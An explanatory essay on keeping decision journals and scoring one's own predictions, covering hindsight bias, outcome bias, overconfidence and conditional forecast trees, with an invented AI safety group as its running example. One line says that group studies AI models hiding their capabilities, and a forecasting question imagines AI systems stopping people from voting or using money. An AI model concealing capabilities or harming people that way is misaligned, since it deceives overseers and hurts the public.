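# Decision journals and scoring one's own strategic predictions

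## What a decision journal is and which errors it is meant to correct

A decision journal is a dated record of a decision, the reasons for it and the results its author expects, with a probability for each result. The author writes it before the outcome is known and later grades the predictions against what happened. The practice grew up among managers and investors. It also matters in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because people there make large choices while believing they have little time. People can easily be too confident about such choices, and the results can take so long to come in that nobody remembers how confident they were.

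The template in the Alliance for Decision Education's *Keeping A Decision Journal* has two halves. On the day of the decision, the journal keeper notes the options, the choice and how sure they are of the result. Some months later, they add what happened and what surprised them.

Few other records include both a decision and a prediction of its result. A diary mostly describes what has already happened and commits to nothing that a later reader could mark true or false. Meeting minutes are narrower still. The guide *Minutes* explains that under *Robert's Rules of Order*, a standard American manual of meeting procedure, minutes cover what a meeting did and leave out what members said. A board's minutes will show that it voted to open a second office, but not what it expected the office to achieve. A list of public predictions comes closer because it can include dates and probabilities, but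 it doesn't link them to choices, and a forecaster can be badly wrong about something they never acted on. A forecaster with an audience also has reasons to publish some predictions and keep others private.

### Where the practice came from

The management writer Peter Drucker (1999), in *Managing Oneself*, told readers to write down what they expect whenever they make a key decision, and to compare it with the results 9 or 12 months later. He called this feedback analysis and had done it himself for 15 to 20 years. It taught him, to his surprise, that he had an intuitive understanding of engineers and accountants but did not get on so well with generalists. He traced the method to an obscure fourteenth-century German theologian and credited it with the rise of the Calvinist church and the Jesuit order. He named neither the theologian nor a source, so this history is best treated as anecdote.

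Drucker wanted people to find and build on their strengths. He asked them to write down what they expected, but not how likely they thought it was, so a manager who wrote "I expect this hire to work out" cannot tell a year later whether she was 60% or 95% sure.

Investors took up a similar habit. In *Michael Mauboussin*, a page on the decision-making blog Farnam Street, the investment strategist recalls asking the psychologist Daniel Kahneman what single thing would most improve an investor's performance. Kahneman told him to buy a very cheap notebook and keep track of decisions. Mauboussin adds that a stock can go up for reasons quite different from the investor's reasons for buying it, and that only a note written at the time will show this. (The Alliance for Decision Education quotes much of this passage as Kahneman's own words, though in the interview most of it is Mauboussin's explanation.)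 The template in Farnam Street's *Decision Journal* adds a range of outcomes, a probability for each, and a line for the time of day and the writer's mood. Drucker and the bloggers argue from personal experience and offer no controlled evidence that the habit works.

Scoring came from research on forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics for a book published in 2005. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, recall that these experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, then ran a tournament from 2011 to 2013 in which five research teams forecast the answers to more than 200 questions about topics from oil prices to changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. The organisers ranked the teams by Brier score,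 a measure of the gap between stated probabilities and outcomes.

Tetlock and his co-authors insist on numbers because vague wording makes it hard to show that a forecast was wrong. "Might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on context. A forecaster who gets it wrong can also say that the event almost happened, or that it still will. Stating a probability and a deadline rules out most of these excuses. But the tournament's forecasters answered questions that other people had written, and had no decisions that depended on the answers. Someone who keeps a journal has to write the questions too, and can easily pick ones that make the plan look good.

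### Two errors of looking back

Hindsight bias is the tendency to remember an outcome as more expected than it was. The classic experiment is by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the reprint of a paper from 1975, describes giving students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. The passage had four possible endings. One group of students read it with no ending. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as what had really happened, so that three of those four groups received a false report. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been in the light of the passage. These are the average answers, in per cent, from one set of students:

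| Ending | Students told no ending | Students told this ending was true |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Gurka victory | 21.3 | 38.4 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, students assigned a higher probability to the ending they believed to be true, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also affected how they weighed the evidence. Students who heard that the British had won gave more weight to the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while students who heard that the Gurkas had won gave it less.

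Fischhoff acknowledges that a rise of this kind is not always a mistake, since someone who learns that the Gurkas won has learned a little about mountain warfare. So he ran a second experiment, in which he gave 80 students an ending and told them to answer as they would have without it. The ending still gained 9.2 points because the students could not get back to what they would have thought before.

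Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, came closer to the situation of someone reviewing an old decision. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they had students put probabilities on 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao. Later they asked the students, without warning, to recall their own numbers. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had. The share was 67% when they were asked after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, the effect was weak, with 57% erring in the expected direction when chance alone would give 50%.

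Later attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. *Hindsight Bias* (2012) counts more than 800 papers on the bias. It is probably real, but it may not be equally strong everywhere. A journal counters it by letting the author look up the old number instead of relying on memory.

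Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Unlike hindsight bias, which distorts people's estimates of how probable the outcome was, it can occur even when everyone agrees on the probability. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

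Across all the matched cases, a good outcome added 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

The original experiment had only twenty students, and each rated both versions of a case, so many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, reran the experiment with 692 people and compared separate groups for good and bad outcomes. The effect was larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence on hindsight.

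Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is sometimes fair evidence of the quality of a decision. If a reviewer does not know what the physician knew, a death is some reason to suspect that the physician ignored a warning. A good journal entry removes that justification by recording what the decision-maker knew, but it may not remove the bias. The students in the experiment had every relevant fact and still rated the physician lower when the patient died. A journal therefore protects better against hindsight bias than against outcome bias, which depends heavily on who grades the decision and whether they see the result first.

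### Three kinds of overconfidence

Both errors contribute to overconfidence. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at Fischhoff's paper, argues that people who underestimate how much they had to learn come to see the past as unsurprising, and are then unprepared for the many surprises ahead.

A journal does not test every kind of overconfidence equally well. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy found that researchers had been using the word in three senses.

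Overestimation is thinking that one will do better than one does. For example, a man sets aside a weekend to paint his flat and is still painting three weekends later. Overplacement is wrongly thinking oneself better than others, like a driver who has as many scrapes as her neighbours but thinks she is the safest on the street. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's estimate is right. For example, a commuter insists that his journey takes between 40 and 45 minutes, but on half of all days it falls outside that range. Moore and Healy report that when researchers in laboratory studies ask people for ranges they are 90% sure contain the right answer, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

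The three errors do not vary together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own score yet believe they did worse than everyone else, while on easy tasks they tend to underestimate their score and believe they did better. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about other people's, so their guesses about both move back towards what they expected beforehand, and their guesses about others move further. Suppose a student expects scores of about 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it proves very hard, and she and everyone else get 2. She may guess 3 for herself and 4 for the others, which overestimates her score and places her too low. Overprecision is more persistent. How researchers ask the question affects how much of it they find, but they rarely find underprecision.

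The form of a prediction therefore matters in a journal. If an author writes "90% sure we finish by June" and often misses, she may be too optimistic about her speed or too sure of her estimates, and the entries will not show which. She can learn more by predicting a range of dates. Repeatedly finishing after the range ends points to overestimation of her speed, while misses on both sides of the range suggest that her ranges are too narrow.

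The usual way to check predictions stated as probabilities is to measure calibration, which is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated person gives each of fifty different events an 80% chance, about forty of them will happen.

### Certainty about timelines and certainty about plans

The phrase "urgency-driven overconfidence" conflates two beliefs that AI safety strategists may hold. One is about when AI will reach some high level of ability (forecasts of this are called timelines). The other is that a plan made in a hurry will work.

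Informed people have disagreed widely about AI timelines. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes statements from early 2025 by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and a month later he wrote that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, which is not quite the same event. A strategist who is almost certain of Amodei's 2030 date leaves little room for error, and if that much confidence is unjustified, the mistake is overprecision. A strategist who felt sure that little would happen before 2045 could be making the same mistake.

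Too much faith in the plan is mostly overestimation, perhaps with some overplacement if the planners think they will succeed where similar teams failed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* separates the question of when powerful AI will arrive from the question of what works if it arrives then. Backing candidates for junior political office is more valuable if powerful AI comes in 2035 or 2045, because by then they may have risen to more influential posts. Detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are most valuable if it comes soon. A short deadline can be a good reason to try a fast plan, but it isn't evidence that the plan will succeed, and haste often means skipping the trial run that would have exposed its faults.

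Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. An organisation skips the pilot of a training programme for safety researchers because it is 80% sure that powerful AI will arrive within three years. It also gives the programme an 80% chance of producing useful researchers in time if AI arrives that soon. Suppose for simplicity that skipping the pilot pays off only if both happen. The organisation then expects it to pay off with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If either estimate should have been 30% and the other is right, the true probability is 24%. The organisation needs better plans if it misjudged the programme, but it needs to rethink its dates if it misjudged when AI would arrive. A journal that recorded only whether skipping the pilot paid off would not show which estimate was wrong.

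So each belief needs its own predictions. For timelines, these should be dated claims about AI developments that the organisation cannot influence, such as whether any model will pass a named test by the end of the year. For the plan, they should be about its own results, such as how many of the programme's first twenty graduates will hold research jobs a year later. Some claims about a plan make sense only if AI arrives on schedule. The author has to write those as conditional forecasts, which give the probability that something happens if a stated condition holds and cannot be graded if the condition fails. The count of graduates in jobs has no such condition, so the organisation can learn from it within a year or two that the programme is falling short, even if the disagreement about timelines is still unresolved.

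## What to write down when a decision is made

A journal entry needs enough detail for a reader to tell later which of the writer's beliefs was wrong. For example, all eight staff at Fernhill, an invented organisation, are working on a three-year research programme that began in January 2026. The programme studies how to tell when an AI model is hiding what it can do. On 1 December 2026, Fernhill's director moves four of the staff to drafting legislation that would require outside testing of advanced AI models. She expects AI to be able to replace researchers within two years, so she thinks the programme's main results would come too late.

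Some forecasters expect it even sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they roughly mean the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without it. They said they had published quickly because the topic was urgent, and that their modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would overturn the main conclusions.

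### Which decisions deserve an entry

Farnam Street's decision journal is for consequential decisions, and the Alliance for Decision Education's is for decisions that make the writer hesitate. The post *concrete benefits of making predictions*, by a developer of prediction software, mentions project timelines, hiring and choosing between strategies.

This advice leaves a lot to the writer's discretion. People who decide case by case what to record can easily skip the decisions they have thought about least, which are the ones they most need to review. Fixing a threshold in advance is safer. Fernhill might write an entry for any choice that commits more than three months of one person's work or would take more than a month to undo. Choices to carry on as before should count too. If Fernhill had kept all eight people on research, it would have been betting that there was time to finish. A real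 emergency justifies shortening the entry but not skipping it.

### What each field is for

The entry should state who will do what, and from when. If the director writes only that Fernhill will "focus more on policy", she can say later that it never fully committed. A precise entry also lets a reviewer check whether the organisation did what it decided to do. If only one of the four people moved, a poor result is only weak evidence against the plan.

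A list of the rejected alternatives, with the reason for rejecting each one, shows whether the writer was choosing between options or defending the only one she had. Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, studied 356 decisions by managers in American and Canadian organisations and found that they developed more than one option in fewer than a fifth of them. Decisions with several options succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the rest. This is a correlation, and the managers who looked at several options may have had easier problems or more time. Nutt also counted a decision as a success mainly if the organisation was still acting on it two years later, and organisations can keep acting on bad decisions for that long.

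The journal should record the assumption behind each reason, because a reason can sound convincing even when nobody has checked its assumption. One of Nutt's cases is an air-conditioning manufacturer that spent eight years trying to develop a part for a solar heat pump. The chief executive assumed that the pump would increase sales, but nobody discussed or checked this. At Fernhill, "our results will come too late" depends on an assumed date for powerful AI, and "Congress needs our help" depends on the assumption that congressional offices will accept a draft from eight people they hardly know.

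The writer records the range of outcomes by describing several ways things could go and giving each a probability, totaling 100%. If what happens isn't on the list, she missed a possibility, whereas a result she listed at 10% may just have been bad luck.

The decision-maker can score only the predictions in the entry that have probabilities and dates. These also need rules, written in advance, for what will count as true. For quantities, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) used a four-step question that earlier research had found to reduce overconfidence. People give the lowest plausible value, the highest, their best guess, and how sure they are that the range contains the answer. Answers in this form can reveal both overprecision and overestimation.

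Another field should record what would change the writer's mind. The rationality community how-to post *fluent cruxy predictions* recommends starting with this question rather than with whatever is easy to observe.

Its author was planning a workshop on strategic thinking, and a colleague predicted whether participants would use the techniques. The author realised that the answer would not affect the next step, because a first workshop was bound to have problems. The next step depended on whether anyone would pay for more workshops. Fernhill can easily check whether it has finished a draft bill, but its decision to continue should depend on whether any congressional office wants the draft. A team that has not written down a stopping point in advance can explain away each disappointment. The heat-pump project ended only when falling energy costs removed the reason for it.

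The writer's state of mind also belongs in the entry. Farnam Street's printable form has tick-boxes for eleven states, including tired, anxious and angry. It has none for rushed, which is worth adding for anyone who feels pressed for time. Nutt found that managers who felt short of time took short cuts, such as copying a respected organisation, and that those who seized on a ready-made idea wanted speed even when nothing forced them to hurry. A single entry can't show whether rushing matters, but after twenty or thirty the writer can compare the rushed decisions with the calm ones.

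The last item to write down is a review date. Without one, people tend to look back only when something has gone very well or badly wrong. Farnam Street's form sets the review six months after the decision. That interval suits a new hire better than a bill, which may need several reviews over two years.

### What a shorter template loses

The software company Atlassian offers a five-line template: the date, the decision, what the writer expects it to lead to, why, and how the writer feels about it. The Alliance's template is between this one and Farnam Street's in length.

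| Field | Farnam Street | Alliance for Decision Education | Atlassian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Yes, with reasons for rejecting them | Yes | No |
| Reasons for the expected result | Yes | No | Yes |
| Range of outcomes | Yes | No | No |
| Probabilities | Yes | Yes | No |
| State of mind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Review date set in advance | Yes | No | No |
| What would change the writer's mind | No | No | No |

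Atlassian's five-line form leaves out the probabilities, so the writer has nothing to score, and the alternatives, so she cannot tell whether she passed over something better. Atlassian keeps the form short because people stop using a journal that takes pages to fill in, which is a fair point. Someone who needs a shorter form would do better to drop Farnam Street's separate lines for the problem statement, the variables and the complications, and to keep each reason to one sentence.

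### Why each person should write a number first

Fernhill's staff should each write down their probabilities before they discuss the decision, because a team that talks first can mistake its agreement for evidence that it is right. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 participants in Zurich answer factual questions five times each, and paid them for accuracy. When people could see other people's answers between rounds, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group became hardly any more accurate.

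These participants saw numbers but could not talk, and discussion can make estimates more accurate. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked 5,180 people at a public event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five, then answered alone again. Discussion cut their individual errors by 31% on average. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of 1,400 first guesses. However, Fernhill is only one group, and a single group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five independent guesses.

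A later experiment is more encouraging for single groups. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of four reached more accurate answers through online chat than by averaging their own first guesses. Groups did better when told to break the problem into parts than when told to combine their guesses. Fernhill's staff could apply this by estimating separately how likely an office is to want their text and how likely it is to introduce a bill if it wants the text.

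Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people to forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a destructive starfish. This is closer to Fernhill's situation than estimating facts about towers. Participants made private estimates, compared them with other people's, discussed them, and then made second private estimates, which the researchers averaged within each group. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after. Some of the largest gains came when people found that they had interpreted a question differently from one another. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, so it makes sense to collect everyone's numbers and not just the director's.

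*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) found that discussion tends to concentrate influence in a few people, which can raise or lower accuracy depending on the estimates the group starts with. Anonymity may limit any harm. *Making better decisions in groups* describes the Delphi method, in which a moderator circulates an anonymous summary of people's opinions and reasons, so nobody has to defend a number in public.

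Suppose Fernhill's eight staff privately estimate the chance that AI can replace researchers by 1 December 2028: 85%, 80%, 75%, 70%, 60%, 55%, 40% and 30%, an average of about 62%. After discussion, the average is 65% and the estimates range from 40% to 80%. The entry should include the estimates from before and after the discussion, because a reviewer who saw only the final average wouldn't know that one member started at 30%.

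### Keeping the original entry intact

An entry needs the date and time the writer finished it, and nobody should edit it after that. Otherwise hindsight bias may lead the writer to "correct" an old probability to match her memory of it. Small changes of wording do as much harm, because changing "introduces a bill" to "shows interest in a bill" can turn a failed prediction into a successful one.

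New information goes in the journal as a dated addition. If Fernhill's estimate falls from 65% to 50% in March, the director adds a line with the new number and the reason, and leaves the old number unchanged.

A spreadsheet is enough for a small team, with one row for each prediction and columns for its date, probability, deadline and result. Anyone can overwrite a cell, so it helps to email each new entry to the whole team the day it is made.

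Prediction-tracking apps automate reminders and scoring. *Introducing Fatebook* describes a website that keeps predictions private by default, emails the user when one is due, and calculates a Brier score and a calibration chart. Users mark each prediction yes, no or ambiguous. Everyone in a team's chat channel can add a forecast with *Fatebook for Slack*, though forecasts should stay hidden until everyone has answered. *Fatebook for Chrome* describes a browser extension that puts a tracked prediction inside a Google document, next to the reasons and alternatives. The app's maker has since written that he spends little time on it, so a team should keep its own copy of the data.

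A database makes sense for an organisation with hundreds of entries, because staff can link each decision to several predictions and search across them. Large funders can reach that scale. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* reports that the funder began recording the numerical forecasts behind its grants in early 2016.

### A poor entry and a good one

Here is how Fernhill's director might fill in the five-line template in a hurry. Both this entry and the longer one below are invented.

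> It is December 2026, and we have decided to shift our focus towards policy. I believe this will lead to real influence on AI legislation. We are doing it because AI is moving very fast and we may not have long. I feel nervous but excited, and it's the right call.

Suppose that a year later no bill contains anything Fernhill wrote, but a senator has mentioned one of its papers in a speech. The director can call that real influence. If powerful AI still looks far off, she can point out that she only wrote "may". Almost no outcome could show that she was wrong.

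The good entry records the same decision.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and time | 1 December 2026, 6.40 pm |
| Decision | From 4 January 2027, four of our eight staff leave the research programme to draft a federal bill requiring outside testing of advanced AI models. |
| Alternatives | (a) Keep everyone on research but finish in one year. We rejected this because the main experiment needs 18 months. (b) Move one person and hire a lawyer who has drafted bills. We rejected this because hiring would take four months. (c) Advise a larger group that is already drafting a bill. We rejected this because we would have less say over the text. |
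| Reasons and assumptions | Our final results, due in December 2028, will come too late. This assumes that AI can replace researchers by then. Congressional offices want ready-made text. This assumes they will take it from us; two asked for our comments this autumn. Our researchers can draft a bill. This assumes they can learn in three months; none of them has done it before. |
| Range of outcomes by 1 December 2028 | Some of our text is law: 5%. A member of Congress has introduced some of it, but none is law: 40%. Nobody has introduced any of it, and our research is late: 45%. Nobody has introduced any of it, and the research programme has closed: 10%. |
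| What would change our minds | If fewer than three offices ask for a second meeting by 30 June 2027, two people return to research. If our average for prediction 1 falls below 40%, we reopen the decision. |
| State of mind | Tired and rushed. I have read little but AI forecasts for three weeks, and a funder wants our plan by Friday. Two colleagues say they are frightened. |
| Review dates | 1 July 2027, 1 December 2027, 1 December 2028 |

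The entry also contains these predictions, with the team's average probabilities after discussion, rounded to the nearest 5%:

| No. | Prediction | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | 1 December 2028 | 65% |
| 2 | AI agents repeat our 2026 pilot study from a one-page question, and two outside researchers judge the result at least as good as ours | 30 June 2027 | 60% |
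| 3 | We send a complete draft bill to at least three congressional offices | 31 March 2027 | 85% |
| 4 | A member of Congress introduces a bill containing a clause we drafted | 31 December 2027 | 40% |
| 5 | If prediction 4 comes true, a committee votes on that bill | 30 June 2028 | 30% |
| 6 | The four remaining researchers finish the programme's second annual report | 31 December 2027 | 50% |

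The team's best guess is that 5 offices will ask for a second meeting by 30 June 2027, and it is 80% sure that the number will fall between 2 and 12.

Unlike the short entry, the longer one shows that Fernhill sees a 55% chance that no member of Congress will have introduced any of its text by the end of 2028. The move may still be reasonable, since a good law could be worth a large risk of failure, but the director can no longer call it simply "the right call". The entry also shows that she turned down the chance to advise a larger group because she wanted more control. If that group's bill passes and Fernhill's stalls, a reviewer will know to question that choice.

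Fernhill will have its first results by July 2027. If AI agents have failed to repeat the pilot study but six offices have asked for second meetings, Fernhill will have some reason to doubt its dates, but its plan will be going about as well as it expected.

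## Turning a strategy into predictions that can be graded

People can rarely grade a strategic belief as they first state it. "AI is moving too fast for our research to matter" may be a sound reason for Fernhill to change course, but a colleague will never be able to mark it true or false. The director has to replace it with claims somebody can check, which is harder than it looks.

### Why old forecasts taught so little

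In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, because his employer, Open Philanthropy, used such forecasts when choosing grants. He looked for studies that had graded large collections of old forecasts, considered grading some himself, and commissioned a new study. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of these efforts.

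*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) reports a commissioned study of 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as the United Nations and NASA. The researchers judged 761 forecasts specific enough to check, but could establish what had happened for only 435, partly because they ran out of time and partly because information was missing. Of those 435, 41% needed a moderate or large amount of interpretation.

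Vague wording caused much of the difficulty in grading. One forecast, made in 1964, was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it did not specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. By contrast, anyone with the right statistics can grade a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000.

Exact wording did not always make a forecast easy to grade. One forecast from 1967 was that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. The researchers found two conflicting sources for the actual number, one of which counted people from the age of 15. Other forecasts were about Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer existed by the time the forecasts came due.

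About a third of the 435 forecasts came true within the time allowed (a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late). That is a poor result for forecasters who were 90% sure but a good one for forecasters who were 35% sure. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters often didn't say how confident they were. He also found few exercises with a plan for checking the forecasts later, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

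Open Philanthropy had similar problems. Muehlhauser (2016) admitted in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that the funder was encouraging staff to make predictions without much effort to ensure they could be measured later. By 2019 most of its forecasts were still imprecise, because staff wrote them quickly and because the things that mattered most to a grant were often nearly impossible, or too much work, to state exactly. Taking more care would prevent hasty wording but would only partly help with outcomes that are hard to state exactly.

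### Five steps from a plan to a prediction

Fernhill should begin by listing what must be true for its plan to work. Its journal entry already names three assumptions, about when AI can replace researchers, whether the staff can draft a bill, and whether congressional offices will take it. Fernhill should add that Congress must act on the text and that the four people who stay behind must still be able to produce useful research.

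The next step is to find an early, observable sign of each belief. A good sign is much more likely to appear if the belief is true than if it is false, and it appears while the organisation can still change course. Fernhill cannot wait for a law to pass, but it can see within a year whether a member of Congress introduces its text.

The next step is to write a settlement rule, which fixes in advance what will count as true, by what date and on whose evidence. It helps to imagine how the rule could give the wrong result in each direction. Suppose Fernhill wants to predict that a bill will contain "a clause we drafted". If the bill merely shares a stock definition that twenty other groups also use, the prediction could count as true without showing that Fernhill had any influence. If a member of Congress adopts Fernhill's main idea but rewrites it completely, the prediction could count as false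 even though Fernhill did influence the bill. Even careful forecasters can miss a gap between a prediction's wording and its intent, as the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra did with a prediction about mathematics that proved ambiguous.

Small differences in a rule can matter a great deal. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) had eight AI models write short-term questions whose answers should help to predict 293 larger events. When two models wrote closely similar questions with numerical thresholds, the thresholds differed in 84% of cases and the answers differed in 24%. For one event, the return of jewels stolen from the Louvre, one model asked whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while another asked whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the betting odds on the jewels' return considerably, but the charges four days later hardly moved them because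 bettors had already reacted to the news.

When a belief has no convenient measure, the grading rule can name a judge. In a study of AI risk discussed below, researchers asked whether a certain kind of advanced AI that can plan would exist by 2030. The answer counts as yes if Joe Carlsmith, who defined that kind of AI, says he is at least 90% confident that it exists. If he is unavailable, a panel of experts decides. Muehlhauser notes that a human judge could make almost any vague forecast gradable, though this is often not worth the trouble.

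The date comes fourth, and it should fall before a planned review. Fernhill's second review is on 1 December 2027, but two of its predictions run until 31 December, so the director should add a dated note moving the review to January.

People should state the probability last, because until the rule exists they may be putting numbers on different events. Fernhill's journal entry listed its six predictions in a line each. Here they are with the rules that the staff agreed before giving their numbers:

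| No. | What the plan needs | What will count as true | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The world: powerful AI comes soon | At least two of three named outside researchers say that a leading AI company would do better with AI alone than with the best human researchers working without it. Each judge has a named substitute. | 1 December 2028 | 65% |
| 2 | The world: AI is already close to doing research like ours | AI agents repeat our 2026 pilot study from a one-page question. Two outside researchers, who do not know which report is which, both rate theirs at least as good as ours. | 30 June 2027 | 60% |
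| 3 | Delivery: we can draft a bill | We email a draft to at least three congressional offices. It covers every heading in our outline of 1 December 2026, and an outside lawyer has checked it. | 31 March 2027 | 85% |
| 4 | Influence: Congress wants our text | Congress's website shows a newly introduced bill with an operative clause from our draft. Stock definitions do not count. If the wording has changed, an outside lawyer decides whether the legal effect is the same. | 31 December 2027 | 40% |
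| 5 | Influence: Congress acts on it | If prediction 4 comes true, the official record shows a committee vote on that bill. If prediction 4 fails, this one is void. | 30 June 2028 | 30% |
| 6 | Delivery: the research survives | Our website carries the programme's second annual report, with results from at least two experiments. | 31 December 2027 | 50% |

Prediction 1 is close to what the director believes, but it takes two years to settle and depends on three people's opinions. Prediction 2 settles in seven months, but it is a much narrower claim, since agents might repeat a pilot study without being able to replace the people who designed it.

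### Conditional forecasts and conditional trees

Prediction 5 is a conditional forecast. The staff think there is only a 40% chance that anyone will introduce the bill in time, and so a 60% chance that they will never be able to grade the prediction. They could instead predict that both events will happen, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. They could always grade that version, but a grade of "false" would not show whether nobody introduced the bill or no committee voted.

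Strategists need conditional forecasts despite this drawback. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast of some event about whether a given action would change that chance. It recommends asking how a forecast would change under different policies.

The Forecasting Research Institute has used conditional forecasts to look for near-term questions whose answers would most change a long-term belief. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks, along with three "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then thought of events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, often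 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. They chose the best one, said what their new probability would be if it happened, and repeated the exercise for two later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram of possible events in which each branch shows how much one event would change the chances of the next.

The interviews led to 75 gradable questions. To compare them, the researchers calculated each question's value of information, meaning how much uncertainty its answer would be expected to remove. Uncertainty about an event with probability p is

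H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the event is certain or impossible. If a question has a probability q of a yes, and the answer would move the long-term belief from p to either p₁ (after a yes) or p₀ (after a no), its value is

H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)].

Dividing this by H(p) gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

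Fernhill can do the same sum. Its journal gives a 45% chance that a member of Congress will have introduced some of its text by December 2028. These are three early questions, with invented numbers:

| Early question | Chance of yes | Chance of introduction after a yes | Chance after a no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do at least three offices ask for a second meeting by June? | 75% | 55% | 15% | 9.6% |
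| Do three offices receive a complete draft by March? | 85% | 48% | 28% | 1.6% |
| Does a committee chair promise by June to introduce our text? | 2% | 95% | 44% | 1.7% |

The chair's promise would be very good news, but it is so unlikely that Fernhill should not expect to learn much by waiting for it. The question about meetings is about six times as useful as either of the others. All of its value comes from the one-in-four chance that the answer is no, because a yes would only move the staff's estimate from 45% to 55%, leaving them just as unsure as before.

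McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters to rate a shortlist of their own new questions and ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The best new question was whether AI would kill more than a million people by 2050 without anyone intending it, and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. The answer would remove 6.3% of the uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best website question. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the website ones. Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance.

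The group was so small that single answers had a large effect on the scores. The best question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. One forecaster gave this a 0.5% chance but said that, if it happened, the probability of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%. That answer accounts for most of the question's score. The scores also depend on people's guesses about how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until the questions settle. Many of the forecasters at first contradicted themselves, for example by making two events together more likely than one of them alone. An organisation can catch this with simple arithmetic. If Fernhill's staff put prediction 4 at 40% and prediction 5 at 30%, they cannot also give less than 12% to a committee vote on a bill with their text.

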